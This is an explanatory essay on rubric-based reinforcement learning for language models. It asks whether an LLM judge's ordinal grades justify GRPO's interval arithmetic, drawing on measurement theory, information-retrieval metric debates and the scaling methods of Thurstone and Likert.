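# Are ordinal rubric scores legitimate interval rewards for policy optimization?

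## How a judge's grade becomes a training signal

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on tasks that have no answer key. A second language model, the judge, uses a list of written criteria, the rubric, to give each answer a numerical grade. Training then makes highly graded answers more likely and poorly graded ones less likely.

Rubric-based rewards grew out of two older methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a scoring model to the choices. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer against a known result or runs the model's code against tests. According to *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, by the newsletter writer cameronrwolfe, automatic checks are harder to exploit than a learned scoring model, but they exist only for tasks such as mathematics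 and programming. Medical advice and essays have no such check, so developers use rubrics to try to supply one.

Large developers have adopted the method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its V4 model series, describes replacing conventional scoring models with rubric-guided data and a language model as judge for tasks that are hard to verify. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sort 19 methods into a taxonomy. Eight of them train with the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm, and a ninth uses an extension of it.

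### From prompt to update

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the whole path from prompt to update. The policy, meaning the model being trained, was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One prompt describes a 50-year-old man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours.

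The policy, a language model, writes a group of 16 responses to this prompt. They differ because the program picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities the model assigns. The judge sees each response separately, along with the question and the rubric, and grades it with a whole number from 1 to 10. The program rescales this grade to lie between 0 and 1, and the training algorithm uses the result as the reward.

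What the algorithm tries to raise is the average reward over all the responses the policy might give. A result called the policy-gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. For a single prompt $x$ it reads:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes $y$ more likely. The advantage, $A$, is a signed weight on that direction. A positive advantage pushes the response's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. An advantage of 1 gives the response twice the weight that an advantage of 0.5 would.

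In the simplest version of the method, the reward serves as the weight. This works on average but is noisy. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes the usual remedy of subtracting a baseline from the reward. This leaves the average direction unchanged because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so a push of equal weight on every response cancels out. A natural baseline is the policy's average reward for that prompt. Responses that score above it then gain probability, and those that score below it lose probability.

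Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate this average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, replaced that network with something cheaper, the mean reward of the group. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

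where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. The derivation by Mishra and colleagues yields the subtraction but not the division, which brings every group to the same spread.

If a judge grades a group of four responses 3, 6, 7 and 8, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.60, 0, 0.53 and 1.07. Rescaling the grades linearly to the range from 0 to 1 would not change these advantages. The response with an 8 receives twice the weight of the response with a 7 because it is two points above the mean instead of one. The response with a 6 receives no push. If the judge had given the weakest response a 5 instead of a 3, the order of the four would be the same, but the mean would rise to 6.5 and training would push the response with a 6 down.

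Because of the division, only the relative sizes of the gaps between grades in a group matter. Grades of 7, 7, 7 and 8 produce the same advantages as grades of 1, 1, 1 and 10. If all the responses in a group receive the same grade, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, as Mishra and colleagues point out. A right-or-wrong reward has only one possible gap, so there are no relative sizes to compare, whereas ten possible grades can produce many different gaps within a group.

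In the last step, the program updates the model's parameters. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive line of the calculation or to the polite opening. To limit the size of the update, GRPO stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once it has shifted too far from its value at sampling time, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The policy then writes a new group of responses, and the cycle repeats. Gunjal and colleagues ran 300 such training steps.

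### One overall grade, or a checklist

One of two common forms of rubric reward is a single grade from 1 to 10, which the judge gives after weighing all the criteria together. Gunjal and colleagues instruct the judge to rate "the overall quality of the response on a scale of 1 to 10" according to how well it satisfies the rubric, and to return the rating in a fixed format. A response that violates several criteria should score lower than one that satisfies them all, but the instructions don't specify how much better a response must be to get an 8 instead of a 7.

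Other papers use the same form with a different range. In two of the comparison methods in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026), a judge grades a complete physics solution from 1 to 5. The judge sees the reference answer in one method but not in the other. GRPO then uses that single grade as the reward for the whole response.

The other form is a checklist. The judge decides for each criterion whether the response meets it, and the program adds up the weights of the criteria that it meets and divides by a total. In the version of Gunjal and colleagues,

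$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. A language model wrote the rubrics, with a reference answer as its guide.

The reference answer to the bicarbonate question uses a standard formula to calculate 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for amounts of dissolved salts). It then recommends giving only about 150 mEq in the first four hours because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria. Suppose response A correctly calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data and recommends the full dose without a warning, while response B recommends 150 mEq and explains why caution is needed but shows no calculation.

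| Criterion | Weight in the written rubric | Weight by category | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 5 | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the lower dose | 3 | 0.7 | not met | not met |
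| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 | 0.3 | not met | not met |
| Pitfall: omits the risks of overcorrection | −1 | 0.9 for avoiding it | omits them | mentions them |
| **Reward with the written weights** | | | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| **Reward with the category weights** | | | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The table has two columns of weights because Gunjal and colleagues did not use the written rubric's numbers in their checklist runs. Instead, they set a weight by hand for each category of criterion: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Response B leads under both sets of weights, but its lead grows from 0.10 to 0.17. Anyone can trace a gap between two checklist rewards to the criteria and weights behind it, but when the judge gives an overall grade, there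 is no written record of how it produced the gap.

Checklist rewards are common in recent training papers, with small differences in the arithmetic:

- Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give all criteria the same weight, so the reward is simply the fraction that the response meets.
- Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, let weights be positive or negative and divide by the highest total a response could reach. They grade each response against several rubrics, average the results, and standardize those averages within the group, as GRPO prescribes.
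- In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), the judge answers one yes-or-no question per criterion, and the combined score, between 0 and 1, enters the GRPO formula directly.
- Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, also start from a true-or-false verdict on each criterion, but they divide the reward among the tokens of the response according to each token's estimated influence on the verdict.

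### Judging one response, or comparing two

In all these examples the judge grades one response at a time, which is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the judge compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

Two pointwise grades always imply a comparison, since the response with the higher grade wins or the two tie. But the grades cannot be recovered from a comparison alone. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a preference for one response over another does not reveal which criteria either response met. It also does not reveal how much better the preferred response was.

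Pairwise verdicts can still produce a numerical reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the judge compares the responses in a group two at a time on one criterion, and each response's reward on that criterion is its win rate, the share of the other responses it beats. This takes more computation than grading, because a group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs. If a judge ranks four responses consistently, their win rates are evenly spaced at 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, whether the best response is much better than the second or only slightly better.

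### Order, distance and zero

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Finishing positions in a race, for example, show who beat whom, but they are the same whether the winner's margin was a hundredth of a second or a minute.

An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, records the size of differences as well as order. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, so it makes sense to compare differences and compute averages. But the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a meaningful zero. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, whether we measure them in metres or feet.

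A judge's grades may show only which responses are better, not by how much. That is enough for ranking responses or picking the best of several. But training maximizes the average grade, so it treats a policy that always earns a 7 as exactly as good as one that earns a 5 half the time and a 9 the other half. This is reasonable only if the improvement from 5 to 7 is as large as the improvement from 7 to 9. The GRPO advantage relies on the same assumption within each group, because each weight is a distance from the group's mean. It does not need a meaningful zero, since subtracting the mean removes any constant that a judge might add to all its grades.

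Designers of rubric rewards do not always address these distances. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists four properties that a GRPO reward should have, but none of them specifies how far apart two rewards should be. The reward should vary whenever responses differ in quality, rise with better performance on the rubric, preserve partial credit, and account for how many criteria a prompt has.

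*GOPO* (2026) describes the GRPO advantage as encoding the cardinal information in rewards (their sizes as well as their order) and proposes discarding the sizes. The best response in a group receives an advantage of 2, the worst receives −2, and the rest receive evenly spaced values in between. For the group with grades of 3, 6, 7 and 8, the advantages become −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2. This removes the judge's spacing between grades, but the update still needs weights of some size, and the algorithm's designers chose the equal steps.

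Each of these methods therefore takes the distances between scores from the judge's choice of grade, the weights in a checklist, a count of wins, or a formula. Training treats all of these distances as amounts of quality that can be subtracted and averaged. What would justify this when the numbers began as a judge's grades?

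## What measurement theory requires of an interval scale

Adding lengths makes sense because the combined length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. There is no similar way to combine quality, since joining two mediocre essays doesn't make a good one. Measurement theory studies which other observations could justify arithmetic on numbers such as a judge's grades.

The standard work on measurement theory is *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky published in 1971. It develops the representational theory of measurement, in which a scale is a mapping from things to numbers that preserves observable relations among the things.

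### When a scale exists, and how much of it is arbitrary

With rods there are two relations to preserve. People can hold rods $a$ and $b$ side by side and see that $a$ is longer, written $a \succ b$, and they can join the two, written $a \circ b$. A scale of length $\phi$ gives each rod a positive number such that

$$a \succ b \iff \phi(a) > \phi(b), \qquad \phi(a \circ b) = \phi(a) + \phi(b)$$

A representation theorem gives conditions on the observations that guarantee a scale exists. For rods, one condition is that joining $a$ to $b$ gives the same length as joining $b$ to $a$. Another is that joining the same rod to each of $a$ and $b$ never changes which is longer. These are claims about rods that an experiment could show to be false.

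A uniqueness theorem describes all the scales that would serve equally well. For length, these scales are positive multiples of one another, as feet are of metres. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2022) uses rods to illustrate what the theorem rules out. If a rod matches $n$ copies of a unit rod, recording its length as $n^2$ instead of $n$ would still keep rods in the right order, but the recorded lengths would no longer add when rods are joined. A rod of two units joined to a rod of three makes a rod of five, which would be recorded as 25, while the recorded lengths of the two parts would sum to 4 + 9 = 13.

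Suppose we can observe only which of two responses a judge considers better. For a scale to exist, the judge must be able to compare any two responses, and it must put A above C whenever it puts A above B and B above C. Any other numbers in the same order would represent these judgments equally well, so grades of 3, 6, 7 and 8 would carry the same information as 1, 2, 3 and 4, or as 1, 50, 51 and 1,000. Distances between grades are meaningful only if we observe more about the judge than how it orders responses.

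### Stevens's scale types and meaningful statements

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether sensations such as loudness can be measured. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that psychologists could not measure them. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, summarize his argument as the claims that measurement requires an operation like joining rods and that psychology has no such operation. The committee's 19 members still disagreed when they delivered their final report in 1940.

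The psychologist Stevens, whose loudness scale had been the committee's test case, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement and not all depend on physical addition. He classified scales by the relabellings that preserve their information, and he considered a statistic appropriate to a scale if it remains valid under those relabellings.

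| Scale | What observers must be able to establish | Permitted relabelling | Example | Statistics that become available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | whether two things are equal | any that keeps different classes apart | numbers on football shirts | counts, most frequent value |
| Ordinal | which of two things is greater | any order-preserving relabelling | hardness of minerals | median, percentiles |
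| Interval | whether two differences are equal | $x' = ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | temperature in Celsius | mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | whether two ratios are equal | $x' = ax$, with $a > 0$ | length | coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) |

The change permitted on an interval scale is an affine relabelling: it multiplies every value by one positive constant and adds another constant. It can change any single difference, but it leaves the ratio of two differences alone, because $b$ cancels in each difference and $a$ cancels in the ratio:

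$$\frac{(a x_1 + b) - (a x_2 + b)}{(a x_3 + b) - (a x_4 + b)} = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{x_3 - x_4}$$

Later theorists turned Stevens's idea into a definition, under which a statement about scale values is *meaningful* if no permitted relabelling changes whether it is true. A meaningful statement can still be false, as in Ferrante and colleagues' example that a Chihuahua is three times as tall as a Great Dane, which is false in both metres and feet.

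Luce and Suppes show how a comparison of averages can fail this test. Suppose three responses from one policy receive grades of 1, 4 and 5, and three from another receive 2, 3 and 6. The second policy has the higher average, 3.67 against 3.33. If only the order of the grades is meaningful, we may leave 1 and 2 unchanged and replace 3 with 2.1, 4 with 5, 5 with 6, and 6 with 6.1. The first policy then has the higher average, 4 against 3.4. The first policy has the higher median both before and after the change.

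When GRPO weights two responses in a group, the ratio of their weights equals the ratio of their scores' differences from the group's mean. This ratio is meaningful if the scores are on an interval scale, but not if they are only ordinal.

### Comparing gaps

One way to go beyond order is to ask the judge about gaps. Is the improvement from response A to response B larger than the improvement from C to D? Theorists call a set of things with such comparisons a difference structure. The goal is a scale $\phi$ whose differences match the judge's verdicts:

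$$(A \to B) \succsim (C \to D) \iff \phi(B) - \phi(A) \ge \phi(D) - \phi(C)$$

Here $\succsim$ means "is at least as large as". The construction works like marking a ruler:

1. Choose two responses, A and a better one B, and call the gap between them one unit.
2. Find a response C that is exactly as much better than B as B is than A, then a response D that is as much better than C, and so on. The result is a sequence of equal steps, which theorists call a standard sequence.
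3. Place any other response by counting the steps between it and A. A smaller first gap gives a finer reading.

The only free choices were the starting response, which sets the zero, and the step size, which sets the unit. The scale is therefore unique up to an affine relabelling.

This works only if the judge can compare any two gaps and orders them transitively. If it considers the gap from A to B at least as large as the gap from D to E, and the gap from B to C at least as large as the gap from E to F, it must also consider the gap from A to C at least as large as the gap from D to F. Finally, no gap may be infinitely larger than another, so the judge cannot treat one factual error as outweighing any number of equal improvements in style.

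The theorem also requires enough responses to build the sequence. This condition, called solvability, holds that whenever one gap is smaller than another, some response divides the larger gap so that one part equals the smaller gap. Without it, a judge can answer every question consistently and still not determine the scale up to a choice of zero and unit. Luce and Suppes note that the possible scales for a finite difference structure generally have no simple mathematical description.

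Suppose the judge compares all the gaps in the group with grades of 3, 6, 7 and 8, and its verdicts agree with its grades: the step from 6 to 7 equals the step from 7 to 8, and the step from 3 to 6 is larger than the step from 6 to 8. Those verdicts would also hold if the worst response deserved a 1 or a 3.5. With a 3, the group's mean is 6, so the response graded 6 receives no push. With a 1, the mean falls to 5.5 and training makes that response more likely. With a 3.5, the mean rises to 6.125 and training makes it less likely. To determine which grade the worst response deserves, the judge would have to compare these gaps with gaps to further responses.

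A full set of consistent gap comparisons shows only that some interval scale of quality exists for that judge. The judge's grades lie on that scale only if the differences between them order the gaps the same way the comparisons do. A judge that can see its own grades might compare gaps by subtracting them, so a fair test would have to hide the grades.

### Trading one quality against another

Gap comparisons are hard to make, but Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed in 1964 that order alone can be enough for an interval scale if two separate factors contribute to the thing judged. The economist Gérard Debreu had reached a similar result in 1960. Luce and Tukey's method, additive conjoint measurement, uses changes in one factor to measure changes in the other.

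Take nine responses to one question, one for each combination of three levels of accuracy and three levels of clarity. A judge orders them from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | Low clarity | Medium clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low accuracy** | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Medium accuracy** | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| **High accuracy** | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Can we give each level of accuracy and each level of clarity a number so that the sums put the nine responses in this order?

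The ranking must first satisfy independence. If high accuracy beats medium accuracy at one level of clarity, it must do so at every level, and the order of clarity levels must likewise be the same at every level of accuracy. This ranking satisfies independence because the ranks rise along every row and down every column. A judge could easily fail this test by rewarding clear prose in correct answers but penalizing it in wrong ones, on the grounds that a clear and confident error misleads more people.

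Independence does not guarantee that suitable numbers exist. The ranking must also satisfy double cancellation, which we can check in three steps:

1. Medium accuracy with low clarity (rank 3) beats low accuracy with medium clarity (rank 2). Raising accuracy from low to medium is therefore worth more than raising clarity from low to medium.
2. High accuracy with medium clarity (rank 8) beats medium accuracy with high clarity (rank 7). Raising accuracy from medium to high is therefore worth more than raising clarity from medium to high.
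3. Both accuracy steps together must then be worth more than both clarity steps together, so high accuracy with low clarity must beat low accuracy with high clarity. It does, by rank 5 to rank 4.

In symbols, let $f$ be the value of a level of accuracy and $g$ the value of a level of clarity, with subscripts 1, 2 and 3 for low, medium and high. The first two steps give

$$f_2 + g_1 > f_1 + g_2, \qquad f_3 + g_2 > f_2 + g_3$$

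When we add the two inequalities, $f_2$ and $g_2$ appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves $f_3 + g_1 > f_1 + g_3$.

Suppose a second judge gives the same ranking but with ranks 4 and 5 swapped. It agrees with the first judge on 35 of the 36 pairs, and its ranking is transitive and satisfies independence. But no numbers assigned to accuracy and clarity can be added to reproduce that ranking.

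The first judge's ranking also shows that improving accuracy from medium to high is worth less than improving it from low to medium, although nobody asked the judge to compare the two improvements. High accuracy with low clarity (rank 5) ranks below medium accuracy with medium clarity (rank 6), so the accuracy step from medium to high is worth less than the clarity step from low to medium. Ranks 2 and 3 showed that this clarity step is worth less than the accuracy step from low to medium.

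The ranking does not determine how much smaller. Accuracy values of 0, 10 and 16 with clarity values of 0, 8 and 11 reproduce it, and so do accuracy values of 0, 10 and 18 with clarity values of 0, 9 and 12. Adding levels narrows the range of values that fit. Luce and Suppes give the conditions under which the values are unique up to an affine relabelling, with a separate zero for each factor but a common unit. These conditions are independence, a version of double cancellation for ties called the Thomsen condition, levels packed closely enough together, and no infinitely large steps. With three or more factors, a suitably extended form of independence implies the Thomsen condition.

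A judge must therefore trade accuracy against clarity at consistent rates across the whole table. Adding levels gives the judge more chances to fail. A table with five levels of each factor contains 100 three-by-three tables like this one, and each can be tested for double cancellation.

A judge can pass all these tests and still give grades that are not on an interval scale. If the first judge used the ranks 1 to 9 as its grades, the grades would be equally spaced, but in every set of values that fits the table, the step from rank 1 to rank 2 is larger than the step from rank 3 to rank 4. Checklist rewards have a related problem, because their designers choose the weights that determine how much a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another.

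### Objections to the rules

Researchers routinely average ordinal numbers, and Stevens was less strict about this than his reputation suggests. He wrote that most of the scales psychologists use widely and effectively are ordinal, and that, strictly speaking, means and standard deviations should not be used with them. But he allowed this "illegal" practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. He added that the error in such an average depends on how unequal the intervals are.

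Frederic Lord, a specialist in educational testing, made fun of the prohibition in a 1953 story. A professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a vending machine, and the first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. A statistician averages them and finds that a fair machine would rarely produce an average that low. When the professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels, the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from", so the calculation still holds.

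The statistician's calculation is sound, but as Annemarie Scholten and Denny Borsboom argued in 2009, it supports a conclusion about the machine, not the players. Averages of a judge's grades can likewise show that the judge tends to give one policy higher numbers than another, but they don't show that the responses improved by a corresponding amount.

Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson objected in 1993 to using scale types as rules for choosing statistics. They argued that a scale type depends on the question being asked and is not a fixed property of the data. In their example, guests at a raffle received numbered tickets as they arrived, and ticket 126 won. One guest compared the number with her own to see whether she had won, which treats it as a label. She then remarked that the room did not seem to hold 126 people, which treats it as a count. Another guest, who held ticket 56, concluded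 that he had arrived too early, which uses only the order. Some data fit none of the four types. A percentage has a fixed zero and a fixed maximum, so any relabelling loses some of its information.

By this objection, no one can certify a grade as "interval" once and for all, but that does not make every use of a grade legitimate. Whether a use is legitimate depends on the training method. A method that weights responses by their distance from a mean needs those distances to be right, whatever the scale is called.

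Operationalists would deny that a score has to match anything beyond the procedure that produced it. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, and Stevens took a similar view when he defined measurement as assigning numerals according to rules. On this view, quality could be the number that a given judge returns under a given prompt, and the gap between 7 and 8 would be one point by definition. Training on the grade would then be beyond criticism, but only as a way of raising that number. A different judge or a reworded prompt would define a different concept, so a developer could not say that one of them measures quality better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, Bridgman later stopped claiming that operationalism was a complete theory of meaning.

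Joel Michell, a psychologist and historian of measurement, thinks it is an empirical question whether an attribute is a quantity, meaning that its differences stand in ratios to one another. An attribute might have only an order, with no fact about how far apart its levels are. Michell complains that psychologists took Stevens's broad definition of measurement as permission to build scales without testing this first. Luce and Suppes also reject the idea that any consistent rule for assigning numbers will do, and hold that the rules need firm empirical grounds.

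Michell regards conjoint measurement as a way to run the missing test. Psychologists have seldom used it, partly because of the mathematics and partly because its conditions allow no error, while real judgements are noisy. A language model judge that sometimes reverses its verdict on the same pair will occasionally violate double cancellation by chance. Statisticians have since developed methods for testing whether violations occur more often than noise would explain. An experimenter can also run thousands of comparisons with a language model without the fatigue that would affect a human subject.

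### The same dispute over search engines

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have argued over the same problem since 2017. To evaluate a search engine, they run many queries, score each list of results and average the scores. A popular score is reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and 0 if no result is relevant.

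Norbert Fuhr argued in 2017 that researchers should not compute mean reciprocal rank, because reciprocal rank is only an ordinal score. It falls by half a point when the first relevant result moves from first to second place, and by another half point when the list goes from having its first relevant result in second place to having none at all. Marco Ferrante, Nicola Ferro and Fuhr later extended the criticism to other common metrics, because their possible values are not equally spaced. They proposed to "intervalize" each metric by keeping the order of its values and spacing them evenly. For example, one metric has eight possible scores for a list of three results. The lowest four are 0, 0.235, 0.296 and 0.469, which become 0, 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7. GOPO does much the same when it replaces rewards with evenly spaced advantages.

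The three researchers found that switching between the original and evenly spaced scores changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replied that differences on an interval scale must correspond to differences in the thing measured, but the values need not be equally spaced. As Tetsuya Sakai had objected in 2020, some users may lose as much when a relevant result slips to second place as when it then disappears. Equal spacing would imply that a drop from 1st to 2nd place hurts users as much as a drop from 99th to 100th, which Moffat finds less plausible.

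Moffat imagines a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the salaries are unevenly spaced, but nobody hesitates to compute the average salary. Ferrante and colleagues answered that these salaries "are not interval scales", so their mean cannot be computed. They concluded from the solvability condition that an interval scale needs equally spaced objects, and they accused Moffat of ignoring meaningfulness.

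By then the disagreement had reached peer review. Moffat (2023) reports in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* that senior reviewers for a 2023 European conference received guidelines describing reciprocal rank as difficult to interpret as an interval scale. In the same essay, Moffat sets a quiz, first asking for the average of eight plain numbers and then gradually revealing that they are professors' salaries. Moffat's answer is $812.50 throughout. Ferro told Moffat that the early questions give too little information to answer and that, once it is clear that no other salaries exist, nobody should compute the average.

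Moffat is right about the salaries. Solvability fails for the four ranks because the $100 step from $750 to $850 is smaller than the $150 step from $850 to $1,000, and no rank earns $950 to mark off a $100 step within the larger one. But solvability is a condition for constructing a scale from comparisons among the ranks alone. The salaries are amounts of money, not the product of such comparisons, and people can add them whether or not anyone earns $950.

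Ferrante and colleagues have a stronger case when no payroll lists the salary for each rank. Suppose we knew only how the gaps between the four ranks compare in size. Salaries of $700, $740, $850 and $1,000 would fit those comparisons as well as the original figures do, so we could not work out the average. Moffat defends reciprocal rank by imagining a market study that provides the missing values. In it, users value a list at 1 cent, half a cent or a third of a cent when its first relevant result is in first, second or third place. Experiments would be needed to show whether real users value lists this way.

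A judge's grades have no payroll to fix the size of each step either. Moffat gives a hospital patient's pain rating from one to ten as an example of an ordinal scale. If the patient says eight one day and four the next, the pain has fallen, but we cannot conclude that it "has gone down by four". Moffat does allow conference organizers to turn reviewers' verdicts into numbers, from −3 for "strong reject" to +3 for "strong accept", provided that they choose the values before seeing the results and can defend them. A developer could try to justify a judge's grades in the same way, by deciding in advance what each step from 1 to 10 is worth and why. Gunjal and colleagues assign no such values in the instructions they gave their judge.

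## Thurstone and Likert: two ways to turn judgements into numbers

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1920s, when they tried to measure things such as handwriting quality or attitudes to the church. They could collect judgements but had no unit for the distance between them. Louis Thurstone calculated distances from how often judges preferred one item to another. In 1932, Rensis Likert proposed numbering people's answers from 1 to 5 and adding them up. Training on a judge's grades follows Likert's practice, though Likert defended his method by comparing it with a more elaborate one.

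### Distance from inconsistent choices

A person who compares the same two handwriting samples many times will not always choose the same one. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone turned this inconsistency into a unit of measurement. He assumed that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time, and that these impressions follow a normal distribution along a scale of perceived quality. The mean of the distribution is the sample's scale value, $S$, and its standard deviation, $\sigma$, is what Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion. The judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment, so the choice varies less the further apart the two scale values are.

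The law of comparative judgment turns the share of times that A beats B into a distance:

$$S_A - S_B = z_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Here $z_{AB}$ is the standard normal value with the observed share of the distribution below it, and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions. It is positive if, for example, a judge in a generous mood has a better impression of both samples.

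There are too many unknowns to solve this for every pair, so Thurstone set out five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that all samples have the same dispersion and that their impressions vary independently. With that dispersion as the unit, the law becomes

$$S_A - S_B = 1.414\, z_{AB}$$

Suppose a judge prefers response A to response B 76% of the time. On a normal curve, 76% of the area lies below 0.71, so A is 1.414 × 0.71 = 1.0 units better than B. If B also beats a third response, C, 76% of the time, then A is 2.0 units better than C and should beat C 92% of the time. A share of 80% would contradict Case V. Four responses give six shares but only three distances to estimate, which leaves three independent checks on the model. Bradley-Terry models, which developers use to train scoring models on preferences, replace the normal curve with a similar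 one and would predict 91% instead of 92%.

Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes impressions normally distributed, rather than claiming that they are normal on some scale that already exists. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct", but he believed that experiments could test the definition, because the spacing that makes one sample's impressions normal should do the same for the others.

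The distances also depend on the assumption of equal dispersions. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens in which B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time. B's dispersion is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's, so the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. Case V, which assumes equal dispersions, would make the two distances equal.

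Ignoring the correlation can cause larger errors. Suppose two copies of an essay differ by one spelling mistake. A judge might prefer the clean copy 99% of the time, and Case V would then put the copies 3.3 units apart, more than three times as far as A and B above. But whatever the judge's mood, the two copies make nearly the same impression, so the impressions are highly correlated. If the correlation is 0.99, the full law gives a distance of only 0.33. Ignoring the correlation can therefore make a difference that is easy to see look like a large one.

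Thurstone's method also needs judges who sometimes disagree with themselves or one another. If a language model judge always returns the same verdict on a pair of responses, the shares are 0% and 100%, and the law puts the responses infinitely far apart.

### Equal-appearing intervals

Comparing every pair takes too long when there are many items. With 130 statements there are 8,385 pairs. To measure attitudes, Thurstone therefore used a quicker method called equal-appearing intervals. In a 1929 study of attitudes to the church, he and Ernest Chave asked 300 people to sort 130 statements into 11 piles, from most to least favourable, so that the steps between neighbouring piles seemed equal.

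The sorters judged where each statement belonged rather than giving their own opinions, and the statement's median pile became its value. Thurstone and Chave discarded statements that different sorters put in very different piles. They could then measure another person's attitude by asking which of the remaining statements the person agreed with and averaging their values.

This resembles asking a language model judge to use the grades from 1 to 10 as equal steps of quality. The instruction at least specifies what the gaps should mean. But the sorting doesn't test whether steps that look equal to the sorters are equal. Preference shares allow such a test, because the distances from A to B and from B to C must add up to the distance from A to C.

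### Likert's shortcut

Likert wanted to do without the sorters. He asked people how far they agreed with each statement, usually with five possible answers from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove". His first scoring method assumed that attitudes follow a normal curve. It used the share of people who chose each answer to work out which part of the curve that answer covered, and set the size of each step from that.

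The same calculation works for a judge's grades. Suppose a judge gives the grades 1 to 5 to 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25% of responses, and that response quality follows a normal curve. The cumulative shares are 5%, 15%, 35% and 75%. The thresholds between grades are the points on the curve with these shares below them: −1.64, −1.04, −0.39 and 0.67 standard deviations from the mean. Likert scored each answer by the average position on the curve of the people who chose it, and the last column shows the corresponding average for each grade.

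| Grade | Share of responses | Range of quality, in standard deviations | Width of range | Average quality in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | below −1.64 | no lower limit | −2.06 |
| 2 | 10% | −1.64 to −1.04 | 0.61 | −1.30 |
| 3 | 20% | −1.04 to −0.39 | 0.65 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 40% | −0.39 to 0.67 | 1.06 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 25% | above 0.67 | no upper limit | 1.27 |

Grade 4 covers 1.06 standard deviations and grade 2 only 0.61 (calculated from unrounded thresholds), so two responses with a grade of 4 can differ much more in quality than two with a grade of 2. Average quality also rises unevenly between grades, by 0.61 from grade 2 to grade 3 and by 1.14 from grade 4 to grade 5.

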